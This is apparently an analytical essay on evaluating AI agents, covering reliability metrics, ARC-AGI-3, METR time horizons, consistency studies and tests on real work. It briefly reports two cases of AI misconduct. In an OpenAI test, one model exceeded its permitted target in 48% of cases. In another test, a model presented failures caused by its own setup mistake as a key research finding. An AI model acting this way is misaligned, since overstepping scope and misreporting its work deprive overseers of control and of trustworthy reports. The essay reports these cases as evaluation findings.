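Separate tests can also fail to measure how well an agent decides what to do and carries information from one task to the next. An airline employee might notice that forty refund requests come from passengers on the same cancelled flight, find a replacement flight that evening, and offer them seats. An agent could pass separate tests of refunds, rebooking and customer messages and still refund forty passengers who would have preferred the replacement flight.

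Part of this problem is arithmetic. If a job takes ten steps and an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the job correctly about 90% of the time. Testers can predict that loss from the separate results, but not whether the agent will notice that the forty requests belong together, because none of the separate tests requires it to.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a little of this, since players have to work out the goal and later levels combine earlier ideas. In one game, according to OpenAI, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves. Success on the easy first level was evidently a poor guide to performance on the rest. The models had lacked memory, which a test of separate tasks would probably not have revealed.

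The player still only has to discover a goal that the designers chose, while an employee may have to decide which of several goals is worth pursuing. Aguilera Briones notes that Chollet's definition doesn't settle whether performing tasks on request is enough for intelligence or whether a system must also set its own goals.

The airline could treat the whole storm as one bounded task and test the agent on realistic storms. This works well when people can agree on what a good outcome looks like. It works less well for a manager's job, where much of the difficulty is deciding what the outcome should be.

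### Abilities that are dangerous even if they rarely work

The airline wants its refund agent to succeed nearly every time. A tester worried that a model could break into a power company's network needs to know whether it could succeed even once, because an attacker can ignore the failures and try again. The useful measure is then pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, would dangerously understate the risk. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, its pass^2 is only 0.01%, but its pass@100 is 63%.

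Attempts are also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms could cut the computing cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold each year, if recent trends continue. At that rate, an attacker who can afford 100 attempts today could afford 1,600 in two years. The table shows how much this could matter if attempts are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Chance of success in 1,600 attempts |
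|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 15% |

These figures could be too high. Some models fail for the same reason every time, so trying again doesn't help, and failed attacks may alert the victim. But a tester who sees no successes in 100 attempts can't conclude that the model is harmless.

The same caution applies to tests of whether a model stays within its instructions. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but even zero in 300 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

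Testers need wide coverage as well as many attempts at each task, since a model could be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test for. A high score on a broad test would at least give them a reason to look further.

This argument counts against using a short list of tests to show that a model is safe, and against treating unreliability as a safeguard. It doesn't count against bounded tasks themselves, because a tester can define a break-in on a practice network as precisely as the airline defines a refund.

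### Proposals to measure generality itself

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns. Other researchers have tried to measure how broad a system's abilities are, and some would drop the idea of intelligence. Dhar and colleagues object that nobody agrees on what intelligence is, and that people did not always prefer to use the models that scored higher on the earlier ARC puzzles. They would define a model's generality as its average performance over all the tasks it might face, weighted by how likely each task is.

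They add that an average isn't enough, because one model may fail only on the hardest tasks while another fails on easy ones too. They therefore plot a model's success rate, ψ(*h*), against the difficulty of the task, *h*, and measure how widely its successes are spread around their average difficulty, *h̄*:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

They define generality as 1/*S*. With a sum over ten difficulty levels in place of the integral, a model that solves every task at levels 1 to 5 and none above has a generality of 0.32. A model that solves half the tasks at every level has the same average success rate but a generality of 0.16. The first model is easier to use safely because its failures are predictable.

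However, a model that solves every task at all ten levels has a generality of 0.11, the lowest of the three, because its successes are spread over the widest range. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models with the same average success rate. It also requires people to agree on how hard each task is, which is difficult when models fail at things that most people find easy.

Krakauer treats generality as the degree to which abilities are correlated, and suggests describing AI systems by the number of independent dimensions along which they differ. This number is 1 if all benchmark scores rise and fall together, and equals the number of benchmarks if the scores are unrelated. For the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer's published figures give about 1.2. Like the general factor, though, this number describes a group of models rather than an individual model.

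In an older proposal described by AGI Society, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test without a fixed list of tasks. A program generates new environments, and the test adapts to the level and speed of the system taking it. This test has a drawback that Chollet identified in tests with computer-generated game levels. Developers who get hold of the generator can produce as much practice material as they like.

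ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version of its test for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require new ideas. None of these proposals has become a standard test of generality, and scores based on human mental abilities also have weaknesses.

### How supporters of reliability testing reply

People who favour reliability tests can accept nearly everything Chollet says about intelligence. They want to know whether a system is fit for a job, and a calculator is fit for arithmetic whether or not it is intelligent. Chollet agrees that measuring performance on a task is perfectly appropriate when people only want the system to do that task as specified. The airline's refund agent is a clear example.

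They can also point out that tests of novelty saturate like other tests. In November 2026 ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version of its test, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third, ARC-AGI-3. The third version had been out for less than eight months, and it could already barely separate the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at least when they used the adapter. A refund test remains useful after an agent passes it, because the airline uses it to check the agent against a requirement, not to rank the best models.

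The objection that general benchmarks saturate is weaker than it looks. ARC Prize expects to replace its tests because it wants to find whatever people can still learn more easily than AI. A saturated test usefully shows that one of these gaps has closed. Saturation would be a serious failing only if someone had promised that the test would settle whether a system was AGI.

A better reply is that we can't tell from a score on unfamiliar games which jobs a system can safely do. A wrong move in ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score a little, and the player can often undo it, but a wrong refund costs somebody money. A system that learns by trying things out could be excellent at the games and still be dangerous in a live booking database, where the airline would want it to stop and ask.

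### Where the two sides still disagree

Much of the dispute disappears once people say what they want to find out, because different questions can require tests that can't replace one another. The airline needs a reliability test to decide whether an agent may issue refunds next month. A researcher who wants to know how close AI is to human learning needs unfamiliar tasks. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks needs many attempts at a wide range of tasks.

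Supporters of reliability thresholds and supporters of broader tests still disagree about general assistants. A strict supporter of thresholds would let an assistant act without supervision only on tasks it has passed, and would have a person check everything else. Supporters of broader tests can reply that this gives up much of what makes a general system valuable, and that staff will use the assistant for untested tasks anyway. The strict rule is reasonable for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as payments, but it would be excessive for a first draft of a letter that an employee will read before sending.

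The two sides also disagree about whether a test of novelty helps predict dependability at work. If systems that learn unfamiliar games quickly also make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar jobs, the airline should look at ARC-AGI-3 scores when it chooses an assistant. Otherwise, the scores matter mainly to researchers. ARC Prize's results can't resolve this disagreement because they cover how well models play the games, not how the same models perform in a job.

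## Whether reliability rises with capability

A model that always gave the right answer would also give the same answer every time, however the question was worded, and its high confidence would be justified. If models become capable enough, then, they will also be reliable, and there will be no need to test reliability separately. An airline whose AI refund agent makes too many mistakes could wait for a better model.

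Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection for a perfect model. They compare it to fairness in classification. A program that classifies everyone correctly can't be unfair to one group by making more errors on it. But current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect this to continue because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The part about harder benchmarks is weak, because a new benchmark doesn't make refunds any harder. A model could become nearly perfect at handling refunds while still failing half of the latest test.

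The objection also starts to apply somewhat below perfect performance. The table shows how much pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, can vary between agents with the same average success rate.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 60% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

For a given average success rate, an agent gets the lowest value if it has the same chance of success on every task, and the highest if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. A buyer who knows only that an agent averages 60% knows very little about its consistency. The buyer would learn much less by repeating the same tasks with an agent that averages 99%.

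A high average doesn't guarantee other parts of reliability. An agent that averages 99% on one set of wordings could do much worse on another, and the average puts no limit on how serious the remaining mistakes can be. So the objection is partly right in theory, but whether it holds in practice depends on how reliability has changed as models have improved.

### Two years of models in the Princeton study

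Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 releases such as GPT-4 Turbo to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.5. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 usable airline tasks from τ-bench five times, then again with reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that had that setting, which removes one source of random variation.

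Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service has a more fixed structure, which makes consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. The separate measures changed by very different amounts:

| What they measured | Change in newer models |
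|---|---|
| Match between stated confidence and success rate | Noticeably better |
| Keeping to the rules | Markedly fewer violations |
| Coping with reworded requests | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Coping with failed tools and changed formats | Little room to improve, since most models were near the maximum |
| Getting the same result in repeated runs | Little improvement |
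| Higher confidence after successes than after failures | Better on τ-bench; no better on GAIA, and worse in some of the newest models |

The two results about confidence can both be true, because a model's percentages can become more accurate on average without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. An airline that wanted its staff to check only the doubtful refunds would need percentages that make this distinction, and the evidence that models are improving at it is mixed.

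Progress in following rules is more encouraging for the airline. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The consistency result needs more care, because an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it. Suppose an older agent always solves 10 tasks out of 100, always fails 70, and solves the other 20 half of the time. A newer agent always solves 70, always fails 10, and solves the other 20 half of the time. Both agents have a consistency score of 0.8, even though average success has risen from 20% to 80% and people can depend on the newer agent for seven times as many tasks.

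A large practical gain can therefore leave the score flat. The same problem affects another of the study's findings, summarised on Princeton University's *Key Findings* page, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. That may be right, but a small model could also look consistent because it fails the hard tasks every time.

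The results for GAIA's three levels of difficulty don't settle whether reliability rises with capability. Most models became either steadily more or steadily less consistent as the tasks got harder. This differs from the pattern one might expect, in which results vary most on medium tasks, which a model can sometimes do, and less on very easy or very hard ones. The cost of a run also became less predictable on hard tasks, where the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took many more actions.

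Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used a single harness for each. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The study includes none of the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so it can't show whether the slow progress continued into late 2026.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

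*Humanity's First Exam* covers those newer models, although it tests single answers rather than agents' actions. Kelly and colleagues grouped its 544 questions into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants of about the same difficulty. The variants change things such as names, clause order or the details of a picture. One family asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

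Each of the 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From these runs, Kelly and colleagues estimate their main result, a family score. This is the chance that a model would get all 16 attempts right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times. The score is strict, since one wrong answer in a family's 24 runs lowers it from 100% to 33%.

The top five models averaged 85.8% on this score, although each got at least 96% of the questions right on a single try. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

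Requiring a model to succeed 16 times inevitably lowers its score somewhat. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its family score would be only about 70%. It scored much higher because it repeatedly failed the same few questions. The table shows how the pattern of failure differs between models.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Family score |
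|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's second and third scores are almost equal, so it hardly ever got a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. GPT-6.2 Sol could solve slightly more questions at least once, but was less reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, would give a mixture of right and wrong answers on 31% of the questions if it tried each four times. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

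Failures that recur every time should be easier to manage, but these would be hard to predict from a model's answers to similar questions. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family of four similar questions, it usually made them all on one question and got the other three right every time. Different models also tended to miss the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A refund agent that handles three versions of a case perfectly might always fail on a fourth.

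### Pictures and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects, and many of the wrong counts were off by one. Another AI model labelled the causes, but a second model gave nearly the same share. The top nine models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures. An airline whose agent reads only typed messages can give less weight to the lower scores.

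Letting a model reason for longer helped with text much more than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Some models, including Gemini 4 Neon, gained nothing overall.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results show most clearly that reliability can change even when the range of questions a model can solve stays the same. At both low and high effort, it answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, but its family score rose from 74.3% at low effort to 92.4% at high effort. The extra reasoning made it more consistent on questions it could already solve some of the time. A test that gave credit for at least one correct answer in four tries would have shown no improvement.

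### How hard the questions are for people

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had sometimes failed, so models look worse than they are on everyday requests. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, which makes people look better.

Even after that selection, people got only 90.8% of the remaining original questions right on a single attempt, without calculators or other tools. All of the top 12 models scored higher than that on the full set. Kelly and colleagues attribute the mistakes to human error rather than flaws in the questions. In the wider set of candidate questions, for instance, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

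Nobody measured people's family scores. If each person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on every attempt, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. But people who understand a question would probably keep getting it right, so the true figure could be much higher. The exam shows that models are inconsistent on questions most people can answer, but not that people are more consistent.

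### Whether newer models do better

The best way to see a trend in these results is to compare a model with its own successor:

| Models | Right on one try | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 96.8% to 97.8% | 83.4% to 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.1% to 97.3% | 79.1% to 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 85.7% to 93.4% | 49.7% to 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.8% to 87.1% | 44.7% to 56.8% |

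Scores rose in all four model families. Only the Claude Fable gain has 95% intervals that don't overlap, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all four. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the rises either. Kelly and colleagues used GPT-5.5's mistakes to choose the questions, so comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.5 would be unfair. But seven of the eight models in the table came out after they had finished collecting questions, and the other, Gemini 3.6 Flash, came out in the last week of collection.

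Single-try accuracy also predicts the family score very well. Ranking the 18 models by either measure gives the same order, except that two pairs of neighbours swap places. Running each question once would have been a much cheaper way to find out which model was most dependable on these questions.

General capability is a poorer guide to reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, but ranks ninth by family score. Refusals and other failures to answer account for only about three points of its shortfall. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon also scored higher than its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, although that difference could be chance. So the redundancy objection is fairly strong if "capability" means accuracy on the same questions, but much weaker if it means a high place on a general index.

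### Time horizons

These questions take people about a minute each. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how well models do longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from March 2025, introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The model may need much less time.

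METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by averaging the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The tasks are self-contained and a program can check most of the results, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's normal working day.

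GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

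A longer horizon usually means better reliability on shorter tasks. If a model's whole success curve shifts towards longer tasks, its success rate at any fixed length rises. The 80% horizon measures this improvement at a somewhat more useful standard of reliability.

### What a constant failure rate would predict

Imagine that an agent has the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

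success = (1/2)^(*t* / *h*)

Setting the left side to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*t* = *h* × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32*h*

Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about three and a quarter hours. Its 99% horizon would be 0.0145 times its 50% horizon, or less than nine minutes.

METR's figures fall further short. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on LessWrong, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 and o3. The table adds METR's original February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

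| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 | 4 h 40 min |

The ratios for o3 and GPT-5 are typical of METR's early results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for the fitted curves, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A curve with that slope has an 80% horizon 0.20 times as long as its 50% horizon.

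Claude Opus 4.6 looks much worse, but its 50% horizon is very uncertain. METR soon corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected estimate. If the 50% horizon were 5.3 hours, an 80% horizon of about an hour would be 0.20 of it, in line with the older models. METR had too few long tasks for a more precise estimate, and warns that any measurement above 16 hours on that task set is unreliable.

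### Why the 80% horizon is shorter than predicted

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but the constant-rate model treats them as equally hard. Suppose an agent meets two kinds of task in equal numbers and has a constant failure rate on each. Its 50% horizon is one hour on the harder kind and ten hours on the easier kind. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is about 38 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.24, compared with 0.32 under the constant-rate model, because failures on the harder tasks pull the overall success rate below 80% early on.

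Repeated runs show that tasks do differ in this way. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on each run of these tasks, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of them. Many of its failures therefore depended on the task rather than on bad luck during the run.

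Broken tasks would also lower the ratio. If 5% of tasks were impossible to pass, whatever their length, a constant failure rate on the rest would give a ratio of about 0.27. Broken tasks matter more at 80% than at 50% because they would make up a quarter of the failures allowed at 80%, but only a tenth of those allowed at 50%.

The constant-rate model isn't obviously worse than METR's kind of curve for every purpose. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared them on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both ranked AI models in nearly the same order and gave 50% horizons of similar size. METR's curve is also only a convenient fit to the data and doesn't explain why agents fail.

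The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates a business would want. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while a METR curve with a slope of 0.6 gives about 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

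### A statistical critique

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The paper instead estimates this relationship from the data, and finds that the assumption roughly holds for most lengths, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

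They tested their method by hiding some families of tasks, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the hidden results. Their estimates beat the standard ones on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which sit in the flat region.

The flat region also makes some 80% horizons sensitive to the choice of tasks. GPT-5's 25 minutes and o3's 20 minutes both fall in that region. If a model's success rate hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a slightly different set of tasks could move the point where it crosses 80% by a large factor. This could explain part of the gap between those horizons and the constant-rate prediction, so the gap is weak evidence about how agents fail.

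Nguyen and Fithian also looked at sets of repeated runs by one model on one task. If all runs were independent, with the success rates that a METR-style curve predicts, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. METR found that whether GPT-5 succeeds depends heavily on features of the task other than its length, and this result extends that finding to many models.

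In their critique, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the results closely matched METR's chart after rescaling. But they warn that nobody knows whether the relationship between length and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest METR had tested.

### How long the airline might have to wait

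The evidence supports the expectation that better models will be more reliable, at least in the direction of the change. Newer models follow rules better, state their confidence more accurately, and more often get easy questions right every time. METR reports that its 80% horizons have followed a very similar trend to its 50% horizons, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

But models become reliable at a task later than they first succeed at it. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, models will reach 80% on tasks of a given length about eight months after they reach 50%. They would reach 99% about 22 months after 50% with a constant failure rate, or about 28 months after with METR's typical curve. These rough extrapolations suggest that waiting for a better model is reasonable for some jobs, though progress could speed up or slow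 down.

The claim that reliability needn't be measured separately has much less support. On open-ended tasks, the Princeton study found no clear progress in telling an agent's successes from its failures, which people need to do to catch its remaining mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2's ninth place shows that a high general score doesn't identify which model will be dependable on a particular kind of question. The amount of reasoning a customer pays for can also matter as much as the choice of model.

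For a narrow job, simpler tests may eventually be enough. Once an agent gets nearly every kind of request right, repeating the same request reveals little, and the money is better spent on testing different requests. The airline would still have to test the agent on refunds to find out whether it had reached that point.

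## Whether general scores predict performance at real work

If broad benchmark scores measure a general ability, a model that leads the capability indexes should also lead on work that no index includes, and a model with a high enough score should be able to do most desk jobs. If the scores mostly reflect skill at tests, model rankings will change from job to job, and an employer will have to test models on each job separately.

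In the results from 2026, general scores predict fairly well which of two models will do a job better, but they predict poorly whether either model is good enough to do it. An airline could use the scores to correctly pick the better of two models for a refund agent and still not know whether either one is good enough to handle customers' money.

### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which publishes a capability index, has also tested whether AI can do its employees' work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, first tried to hand his job over to AI in February. The AI failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt that October.

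Mantell and Stewart gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch AI marked the work against a rubric, a list of what it expects from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

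Even 65% may overstate how well the models did, because the rubric items they met may have been mostly the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A rubric might count this as a few missed items, but the finding would mislead anyone who believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and crammed in so much that the graphic communicated little, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

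The next month Hong reported on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, by then the top two on Epoch AI's index. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

### What a small test can establish

If a model produces no acceptable work on 11 tasks randomly sampled from a job, we can be 95% confident that it would do acceptable work on less than 24% of similar tasks. But Epoch AI's tasks were not quite a random sample. Epoch AI had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. Counting the charting task as a success would make the result one success in 12 tasks and raise the limit to 34%.

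The test doesn't show how many jobs AI could do across the economy. It covers one research institute, Epoch AI, which has its own house style, and an accountant's office might find the same models more or less useful. But one organisation is enough to challenge the general claim that models at the top of the index can do ordinary desk work without supervision, since they couldn't do it at Epoch AI.

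Six models are also too few to compare index scores and work scores precisely. Even a correlation of 0.8 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The October results do fit the idea that general ability matters. The two models that did best at Epoch AI's work, Fable 5.1 and Astra, were also near the top of its index, with scores of 166 and 169. Models with freely downloadable weights struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

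### Research work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figure, which is that agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours.

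Success rates vary widely around the average. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations in which a model learns. On complex programming for inference, which means running a finished model, they fail 75% of the time.

So a manager who knew only the average would know little about how well agents would do a particular team's work. If a team's work were nine parts training-run checks to one part inference programming, agents would succeed at about 74% of it at these rates. If the proportions were reversed, they would succeed at about 30%. The company, its agents and their general scores would be the same in both cases.

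Researchers evidently find the agents valuable anyway, since Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day. This is presumably because researchers can recognise a failure and start again. OpenAI itself still describes people as central to AI development.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to compare benchmarks directly with work. It converts models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizon was 33 times the same models' horizon on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times the figure for Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

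The gap is real, but its size is very uncertain. Some of the tasks staff delegated may have been impossible, for example because a file was missing, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent would barely reach 80% success at any task length. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and with METR's typical curve that would cut its 80% horizon to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

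Employees also choose what to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder and vaguer tasks, so the success rate on delegated work can stay flat while the agents get better. This could partly explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Naam's claim that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand over at work is better supported.

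### Work that needs judgment

One explanation for the gap is that benchmarks and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, both need tasks whose answers are easy to mark. A model may therefore improve fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks can test, and its scores will then overstate its ability at other work.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. Examples include finding security flaws and making programs run faster. The agents did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate what an adversary would do.

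In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested judgment more directly, with tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

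Most new research ideas aren't useful, so how bad the first result is depends on how often a researcher's own first idea for an evaluation is. The second task's result is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with people, although experts often disagree about philosophical arguments too.

Models are improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A model could earn the newer rating and still produce nothing useful if competent designs aren't always worth running. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Someone has to read and judge each answer, so testers collect results much more slowly than when a program checks code.

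Epoch AI found the same pattern in October. The best models did well at coding and data analysis, but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Three organisations with different tasks and graders have now found that models do better on work that is clearly defined or easy to check than on other work. This is evidence against the idea that a single score describes how good a model is at everything.

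### Better than a professional, or good enough for a client

Some benchmarks use professional work instead of exam questions, but they produce very different results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI picked nine large sectors of the American economy and took the best-paid occupations in each that are done mostly on a computer. Models produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field then sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional.

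In OpenAI's updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. The index consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. Both results come from models much weaker than those of late 2026, so neither shows what AI can do now, but the gap between them still needs explaining.

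Part of the gap between scores and performance at real work arises because graders decide which of two pieces of work is better, rather than whether each is acceptable. If a model and an accountant produce budgets with the same wrong total, an expert may prefer the model's because it is easier to read, though a client would send both back. A model's adequate budget can also lose to an accountant's excellent one, even though a client would have accepted either.

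Supporters of GDPval can reply that professionals usually do acceptable work, so a model that ties with them should too. This is reasonable if the grader notices every mistake that would matter in use, but an expert who looks over two spreadsheets may miss a broken formula that the client discovers a month later.

Presentation may also affect the rankings. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the work was plain text, compared with 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. Some graders may have favored attractive formatting. The plain-text tasks may also have been harder for the model, or the professionals may have been better at them.

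The freelance projects were also longer, averaging about 29 hours, while a GDPval task takes a professional about seven. If the failure rate per hour of work were constant, 74% success on seven-hour tasks would fall to about 29% on 29-hour ones, which is still far above 2.5%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the stricter standard, the older models, and the kind of work, since an agent that writes a good report may be unable to edit a video.

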